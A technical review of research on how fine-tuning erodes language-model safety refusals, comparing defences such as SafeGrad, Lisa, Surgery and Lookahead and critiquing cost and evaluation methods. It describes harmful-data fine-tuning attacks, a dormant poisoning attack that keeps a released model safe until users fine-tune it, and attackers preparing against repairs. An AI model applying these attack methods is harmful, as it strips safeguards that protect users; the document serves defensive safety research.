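Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. This is surprising if unrelated tasks change the weights in unrelated directions, because a random update to billions of parameters should hardly affect the few directions on which safety depends. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning may leave safety intact at first but later weakens it.

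Their analysis reverses the roles in the formula for a small repair. The aligned model sits near a minimum of the safety error, and fine-tuning on the task is the step that disturbs it. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the damage to safety is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's answers to safety prompts change when its weights move in each direction. Springer and colleagues assume that F is large in only a few directions and that the task gradient g starts at right angles to them. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by

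Δ ≈ −tg + (t²/2)Hg

where H is again the curvature of the task error. The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but nothing keeps Hg out of them. As the weights move, the slope of the task error turns, and it can turn towards the directions that matter for safety.

As an invented example, let x be a direction that doesn't affect safety and y one that does, and let the task error be −x − xy. Training starts at (0, 0) and at first changes only x. Once x has grown, increasing y also reduces the error, so training begins to change y too. After time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. Damage to safety grows with the square of y, and therefore with the fourth power of t, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

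That fourth power is the main result of Springer and colleagues, and it would explain why safety can seem stable for a while and then collapse. They call the collapse inevitable, but it is inevitable only if H turns the gradient toward the sensitive directions. They couldn't measure this in a language model because it would take too much computation.

Experiments on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, tested other parts of the theory. The Fisher information was concentrated in a few directions, as the theory assumes. After full fine-tuning, a score based on ΔᵀFΔ separated most of the datasets that damaged safety from those that did less harm, but it failed to do so after LoRA fine-tuning. Because the score is computed from the finished update, it shows that movement in sensitive directions correlates with harm, not that curvature caused the movement.

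Sun and colleagues provide better evidence that directions become outdated. Their OGPSA method stopped protecting SimpleQA scores in a DPO run when they computed its reference gradients only once. Even recomputing them every ten steps instead of every five lowered the SimpleQA score from 3.4% to 2.9% and the IFEval score from 63.4% to 61.9%. The differences are small, and SimpleQA scores are low throughout, but updates in a direction that didn't harm general ability seem to start harming it within a few dozen steps at most.

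For a repair, this result is less worrying than the word "inevitable" suggests, because drift that grows with the square of training time is tiny over ten updates, though it may be large over a thousand. Springer and colleagues give a reason to distrust a projection that a provider computes once and uses throughout a long run, but no reason to expect damage from a very short run.

### Where refusals disappear

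Studies from autumn 2026 looked inside damaged models to find out what fine-tuning had changed. Guo and colleagues damaged the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. They argue that the model still detects harmful requests, but that detecting one no longer triggers a refusal. They call this link "routing".

Researchers measured the Fisher information for refusals and for science questions. The steepest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science, so refusals depend on fewer directions. After the model was fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples, the sharpest curvature in one part of the last layer rose 11.2 times for refusals but only 1.2 times for science. This fits the change in behaviour, since the same amount of Alpaca data that wrecked refusals lowered accuracy on science questions only from 90.9% to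 77.4% in a copy of the model trained for that task.

The researchers also copied internal representations from the safe model into the damaged one. Copying the last layer's output restored 96.9% of the model's original preference for refusal words over compliance words. This is less impressive than it looks, because almost nothing happens after the last layer except the conversion to words, so replacing its output replaces nearly everything that determines the next word. Their repairs are stronger evidence that recognition survives. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. MMLU scores rose slightly in all four Llama cases with reported changes in general ability, but BoolQ fell by 10.6 points in one of them, so even a repair this small can damage other abilities.

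Lee and colleagues tested whether a provider can work out what to protect by finding where refusals fail. They damaged six models by fine-tuning them on harmful examples, then copied each safe model's representations into its damaged version, layer by layer. In each model, refusals returned abruptly at a certain depth, which in Llama-3.1-8B was around the middle of its 32 layers. The researchers then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning.

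With 100 harmful examples, all six models still stopped refusing. The damage had moved into the layers that training could still change. In Llama, the depth at which refusals returned rose from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. The location of the damage therefore depended on the particular training run, and the model could lose the same behaviour in other ways.

Freezing did help when there was little harmful data. When 5% of a 100-example dataset was harmful, Llama still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its task. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing may therefore protect an honest customer whose data includes a few bad examples, but not a provider facing someone who can choose how much of the data is harmful.

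Lee and colleagues agree with Guo and colleagues that the damaged models still recognize harmful prompts. A probe they trained on the safe model ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in those models too. But the probe worked almost as well on models that had never had safety training, so recognition seems to come from pre-training. Safety training then adds the link between recognition and refusal. If that link is small, it may be easy to break and to repair, which would explain how ten examples can do either.

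### Removing the conflict during training

SafeGrad, an in-training defence, tests separation in practice by removing the part of each task update that opposes safety. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute two gradients at every step, u for the customer's data and q for the safety data. If u·q is negative, a step that helps the customer's data would make the model less safe, and SafeGrad replaces u with

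u − (u·q / ‖q‖²) q

If the task gradient u is (3, −1) and the safety gradient q is (0, 2), then u·q is −2. Because this is negative, SafeGrad removes the part of u that opposes q, which leaves (3, 0). The model still learns everything in the direction that doesn't affect safety. SafeGrad then adds q, multiplied by a strength ρ, so that each step also trains on safety. It computes q by comparing the model's word probabilities with those of the original aligned model on 100 safety prompts.

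Yi and colleagues first measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict.

| Harmful share | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

Clean data didn't conflict with safety at all, and even entirely harmful data conflicted only slightly, with a cosine similarity of −0.16. Removing that conflict leaves almost 99% of the gradient's length, so it's hard to see how SafeGrad could stop a model from learning harm if it did nothing else.

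Yet the method works well. On Gemma-3-4B, with film reviews as the task and harmful examples making up 5% to 25% of the data, the method's average harmful score was 4.0%, compared with 49.4% for plain fine-tuning and 32.8% for Lisa. Its score stayed almost level as the harmful share rose, unlike Lisa's. Accuracy was 93.7%, against 94.3% for plain fine-tuning, and on news topics it lost 0.8 points. On GSM8K it scored 66.2%, against 60.0% for plain fine-tuning, perhaps because staying close to the original model preserved its mathematical ability.

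It is unclear how much of this comes from removing the conflict. When Yi and colleagues trained SafeGrad on ordinary refusals instead of the aligned model's probabilities, the harmful score at a 20% harmful share was 11.7%, compared with 4.4% for the full method. Mixing the same number of safety examples into the customer's data gave 32.7%. But SafeGrad also trains on a batch of safety data at every step, far more often than simple mixing does, so isolating the effect of the projection would require a version with the extra safety training and no projection. SafeGrad also uses more GPU memory and time. Multiplying the two gives 27.7 gigabyte-hours for the full method, 14.4 for the version with ordinary refusals, and 7.3 for plain fine-tuning.

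SafeGrad recomputes both gradients at every step, so it avoids the stale directions that Springer and colleagues describe. Its effect on harmless data that break safety is less clear. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The attack success rate still reached between 52.7% and 70.6%, and in one comparison the low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones. On such data, there might be little conflict for SafeGrad to remove, and it would have to rely on its safety training.

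### Which findings conflict

Some of these results only appear to disagree. Yi and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to gradient conflict, while Guo and colleagues say safety can be lost without it, but Yi's team mixed harmful examples into the data and Guo's team used harmless ones. Conflict can make the damage worse without being its only cause. Springer and colleagues describe long training that starts from an aligned model, whereas the one-example repair takes ten small steps from a model that has already learned its task. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whole updates from thousands of examples, so their failure to find a separate safety subspace doesn't rule out a short step that restores refusals before much task skill is lost.

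Two disagreements are harder to explain. Ponkshe and colleagues found that projecting with the alignment difference lowers skill and harm together, but Hsu and colleagues reported that Safe LoRA, which uses the same difference, removed most of the harm and almost none of the skill. Safe LoRA projected only about a tenth of the layers, yet Ponkshe and colleagues found no individual layer that separated skill from harm. In Safe LoRA's favour, Lee and colleagues found that a similar projection on Llama-3.1-8B restored more refusals after ordinary harmful fine-tuning than shrinking the update by the same amount, so the direction of the projection must matter. The advantage disappeared when the attacker had prepared for this kind of repair.

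The other disagreement is about the one-example repair. Zhang and colleagues lost almost no performance on SQL and two other tasks, while Aliev and colleagues found that the same method removed most of Llama's skill at school science. Both repaired finished models with very little training, so the stage of repair can't explain the different results. The steps may have been longer in one study, or school science may lie along a much steeper direction than SQL does. Only measurements of step length and curvature could distinguish these explanations.

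An experiment to settle whether safety and task skill can be separated would have to compare repairs that move the weights the same distance, because a gentle method can seem to separate the two simply by moving the weights less. Researchers could fine-tune a model until its task gradient is close to zero, then move its weights by the same series of distances in four directions: along the safety gradient, along the safety gradient without the component that most harms task performance, straight back towards the aligned model, and in a random direction. At each distance, they would measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how well it scores on task examples that weren't used to choose the directions. The tasks should include one that resembles the safety data, such as classifying claims about arson and poisoning, and one that doesn't, such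 as writing SQL.

If refusals return along the adjusted safety gradient while the task score stays level, safety and skill are separable enough to repair the model without retraining it on the task, whatever the subspaces look like. If refusals return only as fast as the skill disappears, and no faster than on the straight path back to the aligned model, better edits won't help and the provider will have to pay for that retraining. The answer could well differ between SQL and arson claims, in which case a provider would have to test each kind of task separately.

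## Are the costs measured well enough to compare?

Published measurements of a single defence's overhead can differ widely. Tan and colleagues found that Lisa, the defence that alternates between safety data and the customer's data, added 15% to GPU time. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, measured 0.42 hours with Lisa and 0.19 hours without it, an increase of 121%. They also measured 51.1 GB of extra GPU memory with Lisa.

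### One defence, several price tags

Lisa's own designers and a fourth team also timed it, so there are four measurements to compare.

| Measured by | Model | Plain fine-tuning | Extra time with Lisa | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, in *Lisa* | Llama-2-7B | 115.5 seconds per 1,000 steps | 8% | 3.1 GB |
| Tan and colleagues | a 7B model | 14.5 GPU-hours | 15% | 0.8 GB with LoRA, 3.2 GB without |
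| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.19 hours on four A100s | 121% | 51.1 GB |
| *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | about 2.73 seconds per step | −1% | 5.7 GB |

The last row has no timing for plain fine-tuning, so its baseline is SafeDelta's time per step. SafeDelta makes its changes to the weights only after training, so its training steps should be the same as in plain fine-tuning. If the baseline were instead mixing in safety data, which took 2.98 seconds per step, Lisa would appear to take 9% less time per step.

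A percentage also depends on the size of the job. Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples for five epochs, or 500 steps. Lisa added 0.23 hours on four cards, which is at most 0.92 GPU-hours. That is less than half of the 2.2 that Tan and colleagues measured, even though Lisa's percentage was eight times as high in Liu and colleagues' study. Liu and colleagues' A100s are also faster than Tan and colleagues' A6000s, so a GPU-hour doesn't represent the same amount of computation in both studies.

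The number of steps may explain much of the 121%. If Liu's team kept all 500 task steps and added 500 safety steps, the run would have taken about 0.38 hours before any overhead from Lisa's penalty term. The 8% in the first row, by contrast, is for equal numbers of steps.

The extra memory Lisa needs depends on whether the run uses LoRA, because Lisa keeps a second copy of the weights it trains. That copy is small with LoRA, but with full fine-tuning it is the whole model, which takes about 6 GB at 3B parameters, 14 GB at 7B and 16 GB at 8B. The 5.7 GB in the last row fits this estimate well. But the 3.2 GB that Tan and colleagues found without LoRA is too little for a full copy, and 51.1 GB is enough for three. Differences in software, such as where it stores the copy and how it splits the model across GPUs, probably explain more of that gap than Lisa does.

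Measurements of SafeGrad's memory and time use also vary. The SafeGrad paper reports a product of memory and time 3.8 times that of plain fine-tuning. The same calculation with Liu's measurements gives 10.2 times.

Comparisons within one study are safer, because the hardware, data and baseline are the same for every method. Surgery, the defence that Liu and colleagues propose, relies on a habit of attention heads, the parts of a model that decide how much each token draws on the others. A head often gives a large share of its attention to a single token, usually the first. Surgery compares that share on harmful answers with the share on refusals, and training minimises

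error on the customer's data + λ × average over heads of max(0, share on harmful answers − share on refusals)

The table shows overhead alongside the results on GSM8K mathematics with 10% harmful data. DSS looks for harmful examples or words and keeps the model from learning them. AsFT restricts updates that move away from the alignment direction, and SPARD and ConstrainedSFT also keep the model near its aligned state.

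| Method | Time (hours) | GPU memory (GB) | Harmful score (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.19 | 97.4 | 27.6 | 64.7 |
| SPARD | 0.22 | 98.4 | 20.6 | 68.2 |
| Surgery | 0.24 | 102.5 | 8.9 | 68.5 |
| DSS | 0.27 | 122.1 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| ConstrainedSFT | 0.28 | 114.3 | 17.6 | 67.6 |
| Lisa | 0.42 | 148.5 | 14.8 | 69.5 |
| AsFT | 0.69 | 138.2 | 16.1 | 68.2 |
| SafeGrad | 1.47 | 128.9 | 18.5 | 65.3 |

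Surgery looks very good here, but its designers ran the comparison and had the most reason to find good settings for their own method.

### Costs that the tables leave out

Finding those settings takes computation that the overhead table doesn't count. Liu and colleagues tried five values of λ. A provider that repeated the search for one job would train for 1.2 hours instead of 0.24, and Surgery's extra time would rise from three minutes to about an hour. If one value works for every customer, the provider needs to search only once. But λ = 500, which did no damage on Llama, raised the harmful score on Qwen2.5-14B from 11.3% to 22.2% and cut accuracy from 90.8% to 86.7%. A new base model would therefore need a new search.

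The same applies to edits that take seconds. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) repaired a 3B medical assistant with Task Arithmetic, which adds a safety vector to the weights much as RESTA does. The edit took 2.9 seconds and raised refusals on HarmBench from 57.5% to 72.0%. But in another run, the edit at full strength left the model refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and lowered its score on medical questions from 50.6% to 20.7%. The 2.9 seconds exclude the search for a safe strength and the preference training that produced the aligned reference model.

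The time per step also leaves out data preparation. Lookahead, the defence that checks a preview of each update, needs a set of harmful prompts, the model's own responses and a harmless rewrite of each prompt. The model has to generate and filter these before training begins. This is little work for only 50 examples, but it would grow for a provider that needed different prompts for each field.

Evaluation may cost more than the repair. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested 400 checkpoints (four models, five datasets, four LoRA settings and five epochs) on 1,840 safety questions each, which gives 736,000 answers to judge. Huang and colleagues warn in their survey that many research groups can't afford GPT-4 as a judge, which is one reason to use free classifiers and short tests.

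### How judges misread answers

Counting keywords takes less computation than other ways of judging an answer, but it can rate a refusal as more harmful than dangerous instructions. One score in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* adds ten points of harm for each listed word, such as "illegal" or "harm", that an answer contains. It ignores word boundaries, so "harmless" counts as "harm". A refusal that calls a request harmful and illegal can score 30, while dangerous instructions that avoid the listed words score 0.

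After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, a model protected by the paper's combination of Vaccine and Booster refused 20% of harmful prompts instead of 100%. Yet its harm score improved from 24 to 20, because its refusals had contained many of the listed words and most of those refusals were gone. The paper therefore relies mainly on a score from OpenAI's moderation service.

A trained classifier makes fewer obvious mistakes, but its errors still distort the score. The filter that Huang and colleagues tested in their survey, with 7.71% of harmful examples missed and 3.64% of harmless ones flagged, is the BeaverTails moderation model, which several papers also use as their judge. If those rates also held for a model's answers, and h were the true share of harmful ones, the measured score would be

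(1 − 0.0771)h + 0.0364(1 − h)

A model that gave no harmful answers would score 3.6%, one that gave them 20% of the time would score 21.4%, and one that gave them 60% of the time would score 56.8%. A repair that cut the true rate from 60% to 20% would therefore appear to remove 35 points instead of 40. That error matters little for a large repair. But most of the score of a model with a true rate of 2% would be false alarms, so a ranking of several very safe models could depend on which harmless answers the classifier mislabels.

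The error rates also vary. Liu and colleagues used the same classifier and got a harmful score of 1.5% in one run, well below the 3.6% the formula gives for a perfectly safe model. Plain refusals are probably easier to classify than the mixed examples in the survey's test. So a provider can't correct its score by subtracting 3.6 points, and would instead have to check a sample of its own model's answers by hand.

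### How many prompts are enough

Even a perfect judge sees only a sample of possible requests. If a model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of them and the test uses n prompts, the typical sampling error is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5 and ten prompts, the standard error is √(0.25/10) = 0.158, or 15.8 percentage points. For 700 prompts, the size of one common BeaverTails test, it is √(0.25/700) = 0.019, or 1.9 points. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a measured rate of 50% suggests a true rate of roughly 18% to 82% with ten prompts and 46% to 54% with 700.

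When a model gives no harmful answers, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero. A model that gives no harmful answers to ten prompts could still have a true harmful-answer rate as high as about 26%. With 700 prompts, that upper limit falls to about 0.4%.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* used ten prompts and one training run per setting. After the attack, Booster alone kept 50% of refusals and the combined defence kept 20%, but this is a difference of only five answers to two. A significance test gave p = 0.35, so a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time even if the two defences were equally good. The paper presents its trade-off between safer content and firmer refusals as a pattern that a larger study would have to confirm.

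A rough formula gives the number of prompts that each model needs for a test to detect a real difference four times out of five:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a rate of 50% from one of 20% takes about 36 prompts, close to the forty the paper suggests. Telling 50% from 40% takes 384. Telling a harmful score of 5% from one of 8%, a gap of the sort that often decides a ranking, takes about 1,050, so even 700 prompts are too few.

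Testing one trained model on more prompts can't show how much results vary between training runs. The paper reports two runs of its default setting, in which the model kept 20% of refusals the first time and 40% the second. With only ten prompts, sampling could also explain that difference. Separating the two explanations would require several training runs, each tested on many prompts.

### What a task score can hide

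A model can score well on a large, reliable task test and still be damaged. Liu and colleagues tested each defence on three tasks.

| Method | Film reviews (%) | News topics (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 94.5 | 90.3 | 64.7 |
| DSS | 95.1 | 89.2 | 57.1 |
| ConstrainedSFT | 87.8 | 84.1 | 67.6 |
| AsFT | 93.6 | 81.3 | 68.2 |
| Surgery | 94.5 | 88.6 | 68.5 |

DSS seems to lose no accuracy on film reviews, but it loses 7.6 points on mathematics. Labelling a review takes one word and little skill, so a model can lose a good deal of ability before its score drops. But a hard task isn't always the more sensitive test. ConstrainedSFT and AsFT beat plain fine-tuning on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K but lost between six and nine points on news topics. Testing only on GSM8K would have missed those losses.

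Such gains over plain fine-tuning also suggest that the baseline is weak. If plain fine-tuning has made the model worse at mathematics, a defence that only slows training will look like an improvement. Tuning the hyperparameters of the plain run first would remove that advantage.

Many papers also do not test general ability or over-refusal. Liu and colleagues report only the harmful score and task accuracy, the two metrics that Huang and colleagues recommend in their survey.

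### When one defence dominates another

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* does measure over-refusal. In a dormant poisoning attack, someone modifies a model before releasing it so that it behaves safely until a user fine-tunes it on harmless data. Lookahead's designers fine-tuned such a model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on GSM8K and tested it on 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 250 harmless ones from XSTest. The table shows the results.

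| Method | Attack success rate (%) | Over-refusal (%) | GSM8K (%) | Seconds per step | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.0 | 18.8 | – | – | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.5 | 3.2 | 61.6 | – | – |
| SafeDelta | 4.0 | 14.8 | 48.1 | 2.73 | 23.7 |
| Mixing in safety data | 0.5 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 2.98 | 23.7 |
| Lisa | 1.5 | 21.2 | 64.7 | 2.71 | 29.4 |
| AsFT | 87.0 | 12.8 | 64.6 | 2.87 | 34.0 |
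| Lookahead | 1.0 | 7.6 | 62.5 | 3.16 | 32.6 |

One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. On the first three columns, Lookahead dominates SafeDelta. It doesn't quite dominate mixing in safety data, because Lookahead's attack success rate is 1.0% and mixing's is 0.5%.

That half-point is one answer out of 200, far less than the sampling error. The difference in over-refusal is 48.4 points, or 121 prompts out of 250, with a standard error of about 3.6 points. If differences within two standard errors count as ties, Lookahead ties on attack success and mathematics and is clearly better on over-refusal. But it is slower, and its peak memory use is too high for a 24 GB GPU.

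The Lookahead paper also averages the attack success rate and over-refusal, which gives 4.3 for Lookahead and 28.3 for mixing. The average produces a single ranking, but it assumes that answering one harmful request is exactly as bad as refusing one harmless request. A provider could weight harmful answers more heavily, but if the scores are accurate, mixing would beat Lookahead only if one harmful answer were at least 97 times as bad as one needless refusal. That weight might be acceptable to a service that handles dangerous chemistry, but probably not to an insurer.

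The choice of safety data can affect over-refusal more than the choice of method. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the designers compared an external safety dataset with one that used the model's own refusals. When they mixed in the safety data, over-refusal was 84.4% with the external data and 44.0% with the model's own refusals. Making the same switch with Lisa lowered over-refusal from 37.2% to 6.0% but raised the attack success rate from 0.5% to 4.5%. With Lookahead, over-refusal fell from 10.0% to 2.0%. Lisa with the model's own refusals therefore over-refused less than Lookahead with external data, so two papers that each chose their own dataset could rank the methods in opposite orders.

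### Curves instead of points

Most defences have a setting that controls how strongly they act, so each has a range of possible results. If a paper reports only one setting, readers can't tell whether a rival defence could have matched the result at another setting. Plotting harm against task performance over many settings gives a curve for each defence. If one defence allows less harm than another at every level of task performance, it is the better choice whatever trade-off the provider prefers. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much harm the provider will accept.

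Lookahead's results change little with its penalty strength. Raising the strength from 10 to 300 on Qwen3-4B-Instruct left the attack success rate between 0.5% and 1.5% and GSM8K accuracy between 73.0% and 74.4%. Over-refusal was 2.0% up to a strength of 100 and 4.8% at 300, so a provider could get a good result even with a poorly chosen strength in this range.

Surgery and the competing methods are much more sensitive to the learning rate. Each cell below shows the harmful score and then GSM8K accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both in per cent.

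| Method | Learning rate 0.0000005 | Learning rate 0.000005 | Learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 14.8 / 47.7 | 27.6 / 64.7 | 43.2 / 8.7 |
| Lisa | 13.7 / 58.9 | 14.8 / 69.5 | 27.9 / 14.7 |
| SPARD | 12.3 / 67.4 | 20.6 / 68.2 | 41.4 / 28.0 |
| AsFT | 15.3 / 27.5 | 16.1 / 68.2 | 19.3 / 71.7 |
| Surgery | 1.5 / 19.4 | 8.9 / 68.5 | 23.3 / 6.2 |

At the middle rate, which Liu and colleagues used for their main results, Surgery has the lowest harmful score, and its accuracy is within a point of Lisa's. At the highest rate, AsFT has the best results on both measures, and Surgery's accuracy is 6.2%. SPARD is safer and far more accurate than Lisa at the lowest rate, but Lisa is better on both measures at the middle rate.

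A fairer comparison uses each method's best setting. Surgery at the middle rate has a harmful score of 8.9% and an accuracy of 68.5%, Lisa at the middle rate has 14.8% and 69.5%, and AsFT at the highest rate has 19.3% and 71.7%. None of the three beats another on both safety and accuracy. A provider that insists on a harmful score below 10% should choose Surgery, while one that accepts 20% could gain about three points of accuracy with AsFT. These are single runs, though, and AsFT's result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because almost every other method did badly at that rate.

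### Grounding safety tests in capability

In June 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues proposed that researchers compare safety at the LoRA rank, layers and number of epochs that give the best accuracy on held-out examples, because companies fine-tune models to do a job well. The task also needs answers that a program can check. Many safety papers use Alpaca, which has no standard measure of success, so nobody can tell whether a company would deploy a model trained on it.

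How dangerous fine-tuning appears depends on when training stops. In experiments on harmless data, safety generally got worse during the first two epochs and recovered later, while accuracy kept rising. A study that stopped training after one epoch would report more damage than most companies would see.

They applied the idea to Safe LoRA, which projects fine-tuning updates onto the alignment direction. They picked one version of Safe LoRA for accuracy and another for safety, and compared both with the most accurate plain LoRA model. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy, then the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, flagged as harmful.

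| Model and task | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA, chosen for accuracy | Safe LoRA, chosen for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B, mathematics | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

For Llama on mathematics, choosing the Safe LoRA version for safety alone lowers accuracy by 18.7 points, while choosing it for accuracy lowers accuracy by 0.7 points and still removes more than half of the harm. This gap may partly explain why other groups disagree about whether Safe LoRA ruins a skill. The version chosen for accuracy dominates plain LoRA for Qwen on mathematics, but plain LoRA dominates that version for both models on science, so no single experiment could have settled whether Safe LoRA lowers accuracy.

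Vishnubhotla and her co-authors also found that a model can fail a safety test because it can no longer write sentences. Training on ARC teaches a model to answer science questions with one letter. Afterward, Qwen-3-4B often answered safety questions with a single letter too, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. The harm rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Safe LoRA brought it down to 5.7% while lowering accuracy by only a point, but part of that drop in harm came from the model writing coherent answers again, so it overstates how much safety Safe LoRA restored.

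They recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case GPT-2:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(wordₜ | earlier words))

If GPT-2 gave every word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Incoherent text scores much higher, so a high value is a sign that the judge's verdicts may be meaningless, though it can't correct them. Another suggestion is to rewrite safety questions in the format of the task, for example as multiple-choice questions for a model that answers in letters.

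Their results also depended on the judge and the test. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe prompts, but less safe on a set of clearly harmful BeaverTails prompts. A judge that counted compliance flagged more answers than one that detected harmful content, because some answers complied without giving dangerous help. For the smallest Llama model, the two judges often gave conflicting results on whether safety was improving or worsening.

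The proposal is sound, but task accuracy alone isn't a sufficient basis for a safety test. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and the researchers used only the unsafe ones, so the most accurate and apparently safest model in their study might refuse a large share of ordinary requests.

### Many repairs under one protocol

SafeTune, the library that Seth and colleagues released in September 2026, removes several of these differences. It fine-tunes models with a fixed recipe, applies repairs through a common interface and scores them all with the same tests. It compares defences applied during training with a plain fine-tuning run of the same number of steps. Its main safety measure is the average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful prompts.

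They fine-tuned four models with LoRA for one epoch on harmless data from up to five fields, and refusals fell in 15 of the 16 resulting combinations. The drop was 0 to 5.6 points after training on mathematics and 26 to 44 after training on Dolly's general instructions. Training on code lowered refusals by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B and 64.5 in Llama-3.2-3B. Many defence papers use GSM8K, a mathematics dataset, as their main task. Unless they add harmful examples, fine-tuning on it may leave very little damage to repair.

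The table compares three repairs in four of the combinations. Task Arithmetic edits the finished model, SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning with a defence, and negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the finished model to make chosen harmful answers less likely. The figures are average refusal rates in per cent.

| Model and field | Original | After fine-tuning | Task Arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
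|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

An edit that takes seconds did best when the damage was mild, but methods that take hours did better when it was severe. A provider could therefore try the edit first and train the model only if the edited version fails its tests.

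Most of the repaired models refuse more harmful requests than the originals did. This could mean that they are safer or that they refuse too much, and readers can't tell which because the comparison includes no over-refusal rates. SafeTune includes a separate test of harmless prompts that sound alarming, so researchers could measure over-refusal without building anything new.

Lisa, Surgery, AsFT and several other in-training defences barely improved on plain fine-tuning, and in tests across model families they left average refusal rates at 22% or less. This contradicts Liu's results. The absence of harmful data doesn't explain the difference, because Surgery lowered the harmful score from 15.1% to 5.5% in Liu's own test on clean mathematics data. Liu's team used full fine-tuning and five epochs, while Seth's team used LoRA and one epoch. The library's versions may also need different settings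 from the originals. Even a shared protocol can test some methods under conditions that suit them badly.

Testing general ability does catch failures that a safety test alone would miss. SCRUB, which edits the model without protecting its general ability, reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero. SafeGrad scored 8.9 points higher than the plain fine-tuned model on GSM8K and 10.1 points higher on law questions. These results come from single runs, and Seth and colleagues don't treat small differences between the leading methods as a ranking.

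General tests can also miss the harm that matters to a particular customer. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusals on a general test fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But the share of answers to fair-lending prompts that justified a decision by sex, religion or another protected attribute rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Repair raised general refusals to 97.5%, above the original model's rate, but 83.3% of the fair-lending answers were still biased. The fair-lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests a test of only 24 prompts. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the difference between the two tests is too large to ignore.

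### What a fair comparison should report

No paper has to test every defence on every model. For another team to be able to use its results, it should report at least the following:

- The plain fine-tuned model as a baseline, with its learning rate and number of epochs chosen for task performance, and the original aligned model for reference.
- Extra GPU-hours and peak memory against that baseline, with the GPU type, the number of GPUs, the dataset size, the number of steps on task and safety data, and whether the run used LoRA.
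- One-time costs separately from costs per job, including the search for settings, the preparation of safety data and any reference models.
- Harmful scores on at least two sets of prompts, with the judge's name, its error rate on a hand-checked sample of the model's answers, and a measure of coherence.
- Over-refusal on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from the same model and settings as the harmful score.
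- Performance on the customer's task, on a harder task and on a general benchmark.
- Results for at least three strengths of each defence, with the same safety data and the same effort spent on tuning every method.
- The number of prompts, the standard errors and the spread over at least three training runs.
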